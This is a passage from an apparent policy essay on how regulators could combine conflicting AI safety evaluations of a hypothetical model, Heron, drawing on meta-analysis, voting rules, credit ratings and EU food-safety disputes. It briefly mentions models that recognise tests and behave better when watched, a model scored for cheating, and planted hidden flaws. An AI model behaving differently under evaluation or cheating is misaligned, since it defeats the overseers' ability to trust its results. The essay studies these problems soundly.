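Statisticians working on AI have recently adopted the same family of models, mostly to describe variation within one evaluator's results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI software for nested tests, in which repeated attempts are grouped by question, questions by benchmark, and benchmarks by broader domain. The software works directly with counts of successes and failures, so a result of zero needs no special handling.

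In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores and has a much wider interval.

The main tool is partial pooling, which moves each estimate towards the group average, with less precise estimates moving further. With the τ² calculated above, it raises the developer's figure for Heron from 2.0% to 2.7% and lowers the auditor's from 20% to about 19%. The institute's figure hardly changes. Reporting these three figures would be more useful than reporting only the 8.0%, because it would show the disagreement while correcting slightly for chance.

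These models are Bayesian, so the analyst must state beforehand how much variation to expect. In the Claude example, Luettgau and colleagues used an assumption that gives about a 95% chance that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. With thousands of questions, the data could largely override that assumption for each domain. For Heron, where τ was estimated at 0.95 from just three results, the same assumption would push the evaluators' estimates much closer together. Anyone who pools evaluators this way should show how the answer changes under other assumptions.

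*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks. As NIST's *New Report* explains, the paper separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A reader of several evaluators' results faces a similar choice between describing those evaluators and generalising to others.

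Other recent papers develop parts of the same structure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) carries uncertainty up from single runs to whole scenarios, because simple averaging can hide failures in particular areas. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds rules for ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) may come closest to the problem of differing evaluators, since it treats configurations such as prompt templates as a separate source of variation. Adding evaluators as another level would be easy mathematically, but getting enough of them to test the same model is hard.

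### When the average answers the wrong question

Each evaluator measured how often its own attacks on Heron worked, so all three "attack success rates" can be exactly right even though they differ. Averaging honest measurements is a reasonable way to estimate a quantity with one true value, such as the gravitational constant. Here, the average of 8.0% is an estimate for an average evaluator, which doesn't correspond to any method an attacker would use.

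An attacker who knows all three methods will use the auditor's and succeed about 20% of the time. Combining the methods might work better. If no two of them worked on the same request, an attacker who tried each in turn would succeed about 31% of the time. For questions such as how well a determined attacker can do, the strongest valid result is a better guide than any average, but it is only a lower bound.

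The same applies to capability evaluations, where a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a cybersecurity test in which better supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. Averaging the two scores gives 38%, which does not describe the model's performance in either set-up.

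Deeks and colleagues argue that a random-effects average is right only if the studies' biases are symmetrical, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel. They consider this unlikely even in medicine. In capability testing, weak elicitation lowers results, while faulty grading or leaked answers can raise them, and there is little reason to expect these errors to balance.

An average is more appropriate than a maximum for propensities. How often Heron misbehaves in ordinary use is a rate over all the situations that users create, weighted by how common each one is. The maximum over a handful of contrived scenarios would greatly exaggerate that rate.

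A serious objection to taking the maximum, even for attacks, is that the highest of many noisy results is usually too high, and the bias grows with the number of results. Merkatas and colleagues calculate that the largest of 16 consistent measurements will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the centre. If 16 evaluators each make 200 attempts against a model whose true rate is 10%, chance alone would put the highest result at nearly 14% on average. The same happens if one evaluator tries 16 styles of attack and reports the highest result. Taking the maximum therefore tends to make a model look more dangerous simply because more people test it.

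The remedy is to replicate the strongest result. In Heron's case, another evaluator would run the auditor's method on new requests against the same checkpoint, with the number of attempts fixed in advance. The new rate should replace the 20% as the estimate because, unlike the first, it was not chosen for being high. If the second evaluator gets 24 successes in 150, the best estimate for that method is 16%. If the second evaluator gets no successes, the auditor's original successes still count, and the two evaluators would need to compare logs.

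Physics offers a recent model for this. The two highest of the 16 gravitational measurements came from the BIPM. Researchers at NIST spent ten years repeating one of its experiments with the original torsion balance, a device that senses weak forces by the twisting of a thin strip. Stephan Schlamminger, who led the project, feared that he might unconsciously steer towards the BIPM's value, so he had a colleague subtract a secret number from some of the measured masses. When he opened the envelope containing that number in 2024, his result did not match the BIPM's. The value published in 2026 is 0.0235% lower, a gap several times larger than the stated uncertainties.

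Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, call their work the first replication of a high-precision measurement of the constant. The team found effects that nobody had accounted for, including one from air pressure, and the new value is closer to the officially recommended one, according to Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*. NIST does not consider the mystery solved, but the replication makes the high value harder to rely on, which averaging could not have done. Repeating an attack on an AI model should take far less than the ten years this replication took, as long as the developer keeps the checkpoint available.

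### Shared tools and flawed tests

Every formula so far treats the results as independent. If the institute and the auditor had used the same attack prompts, any flaw in those prompts would affect both results, and counting them as independent evidence would make the pooled figure look too precise. Cochrane similarly warns against counting the same patients twice.

The formula used to calculate that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones also applies here. Three equally precise evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.25 independent ones. Nobody can estimate that correlation from three numbers, so a reader has to judge it from what the evaluators shared. The simplest precaution is to merge closely related results before pooling, so that results from the same set of prompts count only once.

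Like kappa, Q and τ² can fail to reveal flaws that the evaluators share. If all three evaluators used a grader that missed half of the harmful answers, Q could be small and τ² zero, and the pooled interval would be narrow but wrong. Possolo and colleagues point out that no method based on the data alone can detect an error that affects every laboratory in the same direction. At least one evaluator should therefore use its own tasks and grader, even though this makes the results harder to compare.

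Precision weights don't correct for poor quality either. Cochrane's reviewers distinguish imprecision, which averages out over repeated studies, from bias, which does not. A developer that makes 20,000 attempts with a weak attack gets a precise estimate of only that attack's success rate.

Reviewers therefore assess each study's methods separately from its numbers. For Heron, they would check that all three evaluators tested the same checkpoint with the same safeguards on, that each made a serious effort, and that someone intending harm could use the "successful" answers. Ideally, they would settle these criteria before seeing the rates. Deeks and colleagues warn that anyone who looks for a reason to exclude an unwelcome study will find one, since every study differs from the others in some way. They suggest calculating the result with and without a doubtful study. Without the developer's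 test, Heron's common-effect estimate is 14.6%, and the other two evaluators' rates still differ by more than chance can easily explain.

### Missing results

A meta-analysis can include only the results the analyst can find. In medicine, small studies with disappointing results may go unpublished, so the published ones are too favourable on average. Random-effects models can make this bias worse, because they give small studies more weight than common-effect models do. With many studies, an analyst can plot effect size against study size and look for a gap where the missing studies should be, but three evaluators are far too few for this.

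Results can go missing for innocent reasons, such as an evaluator running out of time, or because someone withholds them on purpose. The statistical damage is the same. If the auditor's result never appears, the estimates for Heron change as follows:

| | All three results | Without the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Common-effect estimate | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Random-effects estimate | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Highest single result | 20% | 9% |

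All three figures fall by roughly half, and a reader couldn't tell from the remaining two results that one is missing. One advantage of the maximum is that losing a low result doesn't change it, so someone who wanted to lower it would have to suppress the strongest test.

Statistical corrections for missing results need assumptions that results from only three evaluators can't support. It is better to know which tests took place, so the BIPM's procedure registers each comparison at the start and generally forbids participants to withdraw. A similar register for AI tests would record each evaluator, the checkpoint and the planned number of attempts before testing began. If it listed the auditor's 150 attempts but no result was reported, a reader could work out how much the missing result might matter. Under a rule that no evaluator's success rate may exceed 10%, 16 successes in those attempts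 would be enough to change the verdict.

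## Turning several verdicts into one decision

If a model fails whenever any evaluator's success rate exceeds 10%, every evaluator has a veto. The choice between this rule and others can matter as much as the test results. Suppose three evaluators each either clear the hypothetical model Heron or flag it as unsafe, and a regulator must use their verdicts to decide whether to release or block it.

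### Veto, majority and unanimity

The regulator could block Heron if any evaluator flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do. Doctors face the same choice when they combine several tests for one disease. Medical statisticians call the first rule "believe the positive" and the last "believe the negative", according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) report in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that COVID-19 surveys have used both. Researchers in Santiago counted a person as positive if any of four tests was positive, while those in Vienna required all three tests to be positive.

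Suppose three evaluators each flag 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Under a veto rule, where one flag is enough to reject a model, an unsafe model passes only if all three evaluators miss it, which happens 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. But a safe model passes only if all three clear it, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Under majority rule, an unsafe model passes if at least two evaluators miss it, which happens 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 10.4%, of the time.

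| Flags needed to block | Missed danger | False alarm | Missed danger with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (veto) | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| Two (majority) | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| Three (unanimity) | 48.8% | 0.1% | 36.8% |

Majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single evaluator. Veto and unanimity rules each reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

The practical burden also depends on how common unsafe models are. If 50 models in 1,000 are unsafe, a veto releases fewer than one of them on average but blocks about 257 safe models, so five out of six blocked models are safe. Majority rule releases about 5 unsafe models and blocks 27 safe ones. Unanimity releases 24 unsafe models and blocks one safe one.

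There are 256 possible rules for combining the positive or negative results of three tests. For three COVID-19 antigen tests, one of the most efficient rules that Böttcher and colleagues found was to count a person as infected if the third test was positive or if the first two both were. The third test almost never gave a false positive, so a positive result from it was enough by itself. If the tests' errors are independent, this rule detects about 85% of infections, compared with 69% for the third test alone. A regulator could likewise block a model if an evaluator that rarely raises false alarms judges it unsafe, or if two other evaluators both do, but it would have to know how often each evaluator is wrong.

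### Shared blind spots

Evaluators who use the same tools, or who test a model that recognises tests, may miss the same dangers. Suppose that 10% of unsafe models have a danger that none of the three evaluators can detect, and that each evaluator independently catches 88.9% of the rest, which keeps its overall catch rate at 80%. Under a veto, the three together miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or 10.1%, of unsafe models. That is more than twelve times the 0.8% they would miss if all their errors were independent. Checking the evaluators one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each still catches 80% of unsafe models.

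More evaluators of the same kind would not help much either. With five, a veto would miss only 0.03% of dangers if their errors were independent, but 10% with the blind spot. False alarms would rise to 41%. With three evaluators, the blind spot also shrinks the veto's advantage over majority rule from almost 10 percentage points to 3. Unanimity misses fewer dangers than it would with independent errors, because all the evaluators are more likely to catch the same danger.

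*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine. If two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people the first missed. In Heron's case, a second evaluator would catch only 44% of the dangers the first missed, while an independent one would catch 80%.

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make independent mistakes, so that the versions could vote. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Different people sometimes made the same mistake, as The Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) recounts. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems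 that must almost never fail.

The blind spot in this example gives the evaluators' misses a correlation of 0.44, which is realistic for AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found the same average correlation among the errors of six frontier models picking the better of two answers. Three of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each more than 90% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier judges from different developers shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did with each other, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* had found more overlap between models from the same developer. Even using a different kind of tool may not be enough, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were also correlated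 with those of a separate class of AI judge.

Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with smaller open-weight models than with each other. Adding five of these smaller models to the six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the panel of three frontier judges reached 93.3%. A good panel needs accurate members that make different mistakes. Nobody has comparable figures for government institutes and outside auditors, but these evaluators often use AI graders and can inherit the graders' errors.

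If three evaluators each miss 20% of dangers, a veto rule misses at most 20%, however their errors are related, while a majority vote can miss up to 30%. This is a good argument for the veto when nobody knows how much the evaluators have in common.

### Weighing the verdicts

A voting rule takes no account of how likely Heron was to be unsafe before testing, or of how much each kind of error would cost. A Bayesian calculation includes both. With the original independent evaluators, a flag is 8 times as likely if the model is unsafe (80% against 10%), while a clearance is only 0.22 times as likely (20% against 90%). Suppose the chance that Heron is unsafe starts at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. After one flag and two clearances, the odds are

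(1/19) × 8 × (0.2/0.9)² = 0.021

That is a chance of about 2%, lower than the starting 5%, because the two clearances outweigh the flag.

Even at a 2% chance of danger, the regulator should block Heron if a missed danger would be more than about 48 times as bad as a false alarm, because Heron is about 48 times as likely to be safe as unsafe.

| Flags out of three | Chance that Heron is unsafe | Block if a missed danger costs more than | Chance with the shared blind spot |
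|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 1,730 false alarms | 0.7% |
| One | 2.0% | 48 false alarms | 0.6% |
| Two | 43% | 1.3 false alarms | 32% |
| Three | 96% | 0.04 false alarms | 97% |

The third column shows when each voting rule is right. A veto is right when a missed danger is between 48 and 1,730 times as bad as a false alarm, and majority rule is right when it is between 1.3 and 48 times as bad. Above 1,730, even three clearances don't justify release. A ratio above 48 is easy to defend if a false alarm means a few weeks' delay and a missed danger could mean help with a biological weapon, but not if the danger is that the model might insult its users. These ranges also depend on the starting probability. If it were 20%, one flag and two clearances would leave a 9% chance of danger, and a ratio of just 10 would be enough to justify blocking.

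With the shared blind spot, the chance of danger remaining after unanimous clearance is twelve times higher. It is even slightly higher than after a split verdict, because a single flag suggests that any danger lies outside the blind spot. That ordering depends on the invented numbers, but multiplying the evidence from three similar evaluators would produce far too much confidence even with different numbers. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that analysts of medical tests can check whether results are independent if they know the right answers, but AI evaluators seldom know them.

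A flag alone also conveys less than the evidence behind it, which evaluators can examine. Suppose a second team reproduces the finding and rules out faulty grading. If only 1% of safe models would produce a flag that survives this check, compared with 80% of unsafe models, then one confirmed flag and two clearances leave a 17% chance that the model is dangerous. Blocking it is right if a missed danger is more than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Checking the disputed finding will often be more useful than asking for a fourth opinion.

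### When majorities contradict each other

A panel may have to answer several linked questions. Suppose everyone agrees that a model is unacceptable if, and only if, it is dangerously capable and its safeguards are inadequate. Three evaluators vote:

| | Dangerously capable? | Safeguards inadequate? | Unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator B | No | Yes | No |
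| Evaluator C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts contradict one another even though each evaluator is consistent. Two of the three evaluators find the model dangerously capable, and two find its safeguards inadequate, yet two call the model acceptable. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. One majority may hold that a contract was valid, and a different majority that the defendant broke it, although most of the judges would find the defendant not liable.

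List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, gives each person equal weight, and treats each question in the same way. A panel therefore has to give up one of these conditions. According to Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, this was the first of many such impossibility theorems.

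The panel could give up completeness and adopt only judgments with very strong support. List and Pettit show that, for three linked questions, requiring more than two thirds of the votes prevents a contradiction. On a panel of three, that means unanimity. A, B and C don't all agree on any question, so they would reach no verdict. The panel could also give up equal weight and let one party decide, which is roughly what happens now when the developer makes the final decision. Discussion might bring the evaluators' views closer until the contradiction disappears, but it would also make their judgments less independent.

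The most promising option is for the panel to vote only on capability and safeguards, and to derive the conclusion from those two results. The regulator blocks the model under this premise-based method, but releases it under a conclusion-based method, which counts only the votes in the last column.

Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, compared how often the two methods reach the truth. Premise-based voting is clearly better at getting the right answer for the right reasons. If only the answer matters, it is still usually better. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) extended the analysis and also favoured premise-based voting. Suppose each of three evaluators answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently. If the model is unacceptable, premise-based voting wrongly releases it 20% of the time and conclusion-based voting 30%. If the model is dangerously capable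 but well protected, premise-based voting wrongly blocks it 9% of the time and conclusion-based voting 7%. A regulator who worries more about missed danger should therefore prefer premise-based voting.

The result can depend on who writes the questions, though. In another of List and Pettit's examples, workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for the sacrifice, but every worker opposes making it. An AI panel with three premises could similarly block a model that all its members consider acceptable, which would be hard to defend in public. The panel should at least agree on the questions before anyone sees the results.

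Yes-or-no votes also hide doubt. Suppose evaluators are 70% sure that a model is dangerously capable and 70% sure that its safeguards are inadequate. Two "yes" votes make the model unacceptable, but if the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) instead carries probabilities from each claim through to the overall conclusion, although it multiplies them, which also assumes that the claims are independent.

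### Weighting evaluators by past accuracy

A regulator could give more weight to evaluators with better records. In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to do this for expert judgment. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

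Out of ten 90% ranges, about one should miss the true value. An accurate expert would have three or more misses about 7% of the time by chance, and five or more about 0.2% of the time. Cooke's method uses this kind of probability as an accuracy score. It then multiplies that by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because a range wide enough to include every possible value would never miss but would be uninformative. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

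Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes where nine experts answered 13 calibration questions. The best expert had an accuracy score of 0.45 and the worst about a billionth. Weighting everyone equally gave a combined score of 0.044, while Cooke's weights gave 0.928 by relying on only two of the nine. Across 33 studies, only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05. Asking experts to rate each other is a poor substitute for calibration questions, because their ratings follow experience and publications and don't predict accuracy. An AI evaluator's reputation may not predict its accuracy either.

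Weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so researchers have set weights on some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Resources' *respectability looming for expert judgment* reports the results of such tests for 62 studies and concludes that weighting by performance is worthwhile.

There are few known outcomes against which to score AI evaluators. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the catastrophes of most concern have not happened, and that records of near misses are poor. If a regulator blocks a model, nobody learns whether it would have been safe, and a released model that causes no harm for a year may still have been dangerous. If 5% of models are unsafe, finding ten unsafe ones would take about 200 models. An evaluator that caught eight of those ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from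 44% to 97%.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts make estimates, discuss them and revise them, using simple calibration exercises. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measured how far such experts' estimates were from the group's average, which shows how much they disagree but not who is right. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for easy and hard tasks. If all experts were weighted equally, these two experts' estimates would count as much as anyone else's.

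Catastrophes are too rare to use for scoring evaluators, but short-term predictions could take their place. Colson and Cooke suggest taking calibration questions from reports that are about to appear, so AI evaluators could predict the results of an unpublished uplift study or the score that another institute will get. A developer could also train a model with a hidden flaw and see which evaluators find it. It is uncertain whether skill at these tasks carries over to judging rare disasters. Cooke's method also gave all the weight to a single expert in up to 15 of the 33 studies, which is risky when any one evaluator may have blind spots. For now, these scores seem more useful for giving less weight to evaluators that do badly than for choosing one to trust.

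### The Basel rule for split ratings

When credit rating agencies disagree about a borrower, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* requires a bank to use the second most favourable rating, however many ratings there are. If there are only two, this is the one that implies more risk. The more risk the chosen rating implies, the more capital the bank must hold against the loan.

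Suppose Heron's developer rates its risk "low" and an outside auditor rates it "critical". The Basel rule gives "critical". If a government institute then rates the risk "moderate", the result drops to "moderate", and the auditor's finding no longer has any effect. When evaluators only flag or clear a model, any two clearances are enough for release. With the independent evaluators from before, the error rates are:

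| Number of evaluators | Flags needed to block | Missed danger | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 26.3% | 0.05% |

Because the rule requires only two clearances, each extra evaluator makes it more likely that a dangerous model will pass, and a developer would have an incentive to keep adding evaluators until two cleared its model. The Basel Committee forbids banks to "cherry-pick" ratings, but adding evaluators would weaken the protection even if the developer did so honestly.

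The rule makes more sense for banks. A bank has many loans, and its capital can absorb the occasional bad one. Rating agencies also have to validate their methods against past experience and publish how often borrowers in each category defaulted, which AI evaluators can't yet do for catastrophic risks.

Reversing the banking rule would suit AI better. If any two flags block a model, regardless of panel size, a panel of five misses 0.7% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 8.1% of safe ones. Giving each of the five evaluators a veto raises false alarms on 41% of safe models. It is worth keeping the banking rule's requirements that the rule be set before anyone knows the ratings and that banks use their chosen agencies consistently.

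### Matching the rule to the finding

One sound demonstration by any evaluator should be enough to establish that a model has a capability, since failures elsewhere may only reflect weak elicitation. Jackson and colleagues note that enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while many current methods probably give lower bounds. The best argument against this rule is that it gives the most power to the evaluator with the loosest grading, and that each added evaluator makes false alarms more likely. Replication would solve much of this problem, but outside evaluators may have only two or three weeks before release. The sensible default is to treat the model as capable while someone checks the result. That is acceptable if crossing the threshold means adding safeguards, but much less so if it means cancelling the release.

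A reproducible attack on the safeguards of the version meant for release should block the release until the developer has fixed the weakness and an evaluator has tested it again. But a determined evaluator may be able to break almost any safeguard, so a strict veto could block every model. The regulator would have to decide in advance how much time and skill an attack can require and still count. Any such limit is a guess about real attackers, and it can fail suddenly, because others can easily copy an attack once someone publishes it.

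Propensity is a rate, so it is better to combine the evaluators' results into one estimate than to use a veto or a vote. A regulator could pool the rates from comparable tests, giving more weight to realistic tests, and then do the Bayesian calculation, taking into account how bad each kind of error would be.

Evaluation awareness is the most serious problem for this approach, since it can make every evaluator's clean result wrong for the same reason. If three clearances provide only as much evidence as one, a 5% chance of danger falls to 1.2%, rather than the 0.06% it would reach if they were independent. If the model recognises every test, the clearances may provide no evidence of safety. Until evaluators can show that a model behaves equally well when it doesn't suspect a test, a well-documented severe act should outweigh several clean reports.

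## How food, medicines and intelligence agencies handle diverging findings

A rule for combining verdicts is useful only after someone has noticed that they conflict and found out why. Food regulators, medicines regulators and intelligence agencies have procedures for both steps. These procedures differ in who has to look for disagreements, who has to respond, what becomes public and who decides.

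### Article 30: a duty to explain disagreement

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks from food for the European Union. Article 30 of the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) requires EFSA to look for possible conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of other bodies doing similar work. When it finds one, it must contact the other body to ensure that both have all the relevant information and to identify the points in dispute. The two must then try to resolve the disagreement. If they can't, they must publish a joint report that describes the disputed issues, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method.

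An amendment adopted in November 2025 introduced the explicit duty to give reasons. The earlier version required the two bodies only to clarify the disputed issues and identify the uncertainties. Paulus proposed a six-month deadline for the joint report in *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*, but the adopted text sets none.

Article 30 does not let either body overrule the other. EFSA gives scientific advice, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to do about a risk, taking other legitimate factors into account. If harm is possible but the science is uncertain, they may impose provisional restrictions, which must be proportionate and reviewed later. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can also ask EFSA to commission new studies to check the evidence. EFSA's expert panels decide by majority, and EFSA must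 publish any minority opinions.

### Bisphenol A: two limits a thousandfold apart

Manufacturers have long used bisphenol A in some plastics and in the linings of food cans. In April 2023 EFSA lowered the chemical's tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can safely consume every day for life, from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2. Older exposure estimates suggested that people of all ages were exceeding the new limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected EFSA's limit and calculated its own limit of 200 nanograms per kilogram.

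Britain's Committee on Toxicity, which advises the government on chemicals in food, compared the two calculations. The figures in COT (2026) show where they part ways:

| | EFSA | BfR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effect | More Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in the offspring of exposed mice | Lower sperm count in rats |
| Starting dose per kilogram per day | 530 ng | 26,000 ng in one study, 50,000 ng in another |
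| Factor for converting the animal dose to a human one | 0.0155 | A range, mostly from 0.2 to 1.55 |
| Allowance for uncertainty | Divide by 50 | Calculate a range of possible limits and use the low end |
| Daily limit per kilogram | 0.2 ng | 200 ng |

EFSA calculated its limit as 530 × 0.0155 / 50, or 0.16, and rounded it up to 0.2. BfR's two studies gave ranges that began at 140 and 200 nanograms, which average 170, or 200 after rounding.

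Because both institutes published their steps, a reader can change one step at a time. If EFSA had used BfR's range of conversion factors and changed nothing else, its limit would have been between 2 and 16 nanograms instead of 0.2, which is still at least 12 times lower than BfR's limit. Much of the gap therefore comes from the conversion factor, and the rest comes from the choice of effect and the treatment of uncertainty.

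Better measurements could probably settle the argument about the conversion factor. BfR objects that EFSA took its factor from a study that tracked bisphenol A in the blood of only one or two mice for an hour. Two other studies followed enough animals for 24 hours and got clearly different results. BfR also points out that the mice in EFSA's key experiment lived in cages made of polycarbonate, which is produced from bisphenol A. The mice probably absorbed some from their cages and feed, so nobody knows what dose they received. A faulty test environment can similarly distort an AI agent's score.

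The choice of effect is harder to settle. EFSA considers the increase in Th17 cells harmful because these cells play a part in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and asthma. BfR replies that the healthy mice showed no ill effects, and that it is unclear whether the cells cause such diseases or merely accompany them. It cites a two-year study of rats that covered more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harm, even at 125 million times EFSA's limit. EFSA answers that the American research programme behind that study did not examine Th17 cells in mice, which would make the study's finding weak evidence here.

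EFSA also had to write a joint report with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has an interest because bisphenol A can leak into medicines from their packaging. The EMA had raised its objections during a public consultation that ended in February 2022, and the two agencies met that November. EFSA and EMA (2023) agree that the mice had more Th17 cells but disagree about what that proves. The EMA wants direct evidence that an early biological change leads to illness, while EFSA is willing to infer the link from the evidence as a whole. The agencies concluded that they could not agree, because they have different purposes, methods and definitions of harm.

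That report is only eight pages long, but a decision-maker can learn from it what evidence might resolve the disagreement, which neither limit shows. Evidence that the extra cells go on to cause disease might change the EMA's position. Repeating the mouse experiment would not, because the EMA already accepts its result.

The European Commission banned bisphenol A in most materials that touch food in December 2024, after a vote by the member states. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) bases the ban on EFSA's opinion. It also says that no laboratory method could reliably check a limit as strict as the one EFSA's figure implied, so a ban was more practical than a new limit. It does not mention the objections from BfR or the EMA or explain why the Commission sided with EFSA, although Article 30 had made the scientists explain their disagreement.

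Others reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed four studies of bisphenol A's effects on sperm, all of which BfR had also discussed. BfR had based its limit on the two that found harm, but the FDA thought the two that found no harm were stronger, and it kept its existing advice. Repeating the whole assessment would have taken COT too long, so it compared EFSA's and BfR's methods, searched for newer studies and adopted BfR's limit. Britain's Food Standards Agency had still proposed a ban in October 2025, leaving the final decision to ministers, which shows that scientific bodies can disagree about a safe limit by a factor of a thousand and still give their governments grounds for the same policy.

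### What AI evaluators could copy from Article 30

AI evaluators could follow the same steps without new laws. Two evaluators with conflicting results could exchange their data, list what they agree on and publish a table like the one above, with rows for the checkpoint, the safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the threshold. They could then recalculate the result, changing one row at a time, as METR did when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating three ways.

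The legal duty is harder to copy. EFSA must look for conflicting findings and publish what it cannot resolve, while Britain's AISI cannot even compel a developer to give it a model. EU law also lets a company that applies to EFSA ask it to withhold details of a manufacturing process, but not details that matter for assessing safety. AI evaluators would need a different rule, because working instructions for an attack are the best evidence that a model is dangerous and also the most dangerous details to publish. They could send such details to a government and publish the rest.

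Bisphenol A is also easier to study than an AI model. It is the same molecule in every laboratory, so scientists can repeat a disputed measurement ten years later, whereas a developer may withdraw a disputed checkpoint within months.

The other obstacle is time. EFSA's joint reports appeared almost 14 months after the consultation ended, while outside evaluators may have only two or three weeks before a release. In that time, they could realistically write a one-page statement of the disputed points. Provisional restrictions, like those EU food law allows, could apply until those points are resolved. For example, a developer might keep an extra filter on or limit access to vetted users.

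### Glyphosate: partly different questions

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

EFSA was then reviewing whether glyphosate should keep its EU approval. According to EFSA's *Glyphosate*, the companies seeking renewal sent their evidence to Germany for a first assessment, which EFSA then reviewed with experts from the member states. The Commission asked EFSA to consider IARC's findings as part of that review (EFSA, 2015). EFSA therefore had to respond to IARC in public instead of only publishing a different answer.

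IARC's categories describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. EFSA was advising on whether to approve an ingredient, so it had to consider what level of exposure is safe. But this difference in purpose can't fully explain the diverging findings, because EFSA also reviewed whether glyphosate met the EU's own criteria for a carcinogen, which is close to what IARC assessed.

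IARC and EFSA also used partly different evidence. IARC relied on publicly available studies, including studies of weedkillers that contain glyphosate along with other chemicals. EFSA had the companies' original studies too, and it gave more weight to tests of glyphosate alone. In its fact sheet, EFSA (2015) says this distinction between the ingredient and the finished product "mainly explains" the disagreement.

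IARC's account casts doubt on that. IARC says its evidence of cancer in animals came from studies of pure glyphosate. It also says it found strong evidence that both pure glyphosate and the products damage genetic material. EFSA wrote in a letter to one of its critics that both bodies had used the same epidemiological studies of people. IARC considered those studies limited evidence of cancer. At least part of the disagreement was therefore about how to weigh the same evidence, and separating the ingredient from the product would not have resolved that part.

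The same conflict arose within the WHO, whose joint expert committee on pesticide residues did not share IARC's view. The WHO set up a task force to find out why, according to BfR's *Frequently asked questions regarding the different assessments of the carcinogenic effect*. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency again found that the evidence did not meet the EU's criteria for a stricter classification, according to its *Glyphosate* (2022). That supports EFSA's reading of the EU criteria but does not show that IARC misapplied its own criteria.

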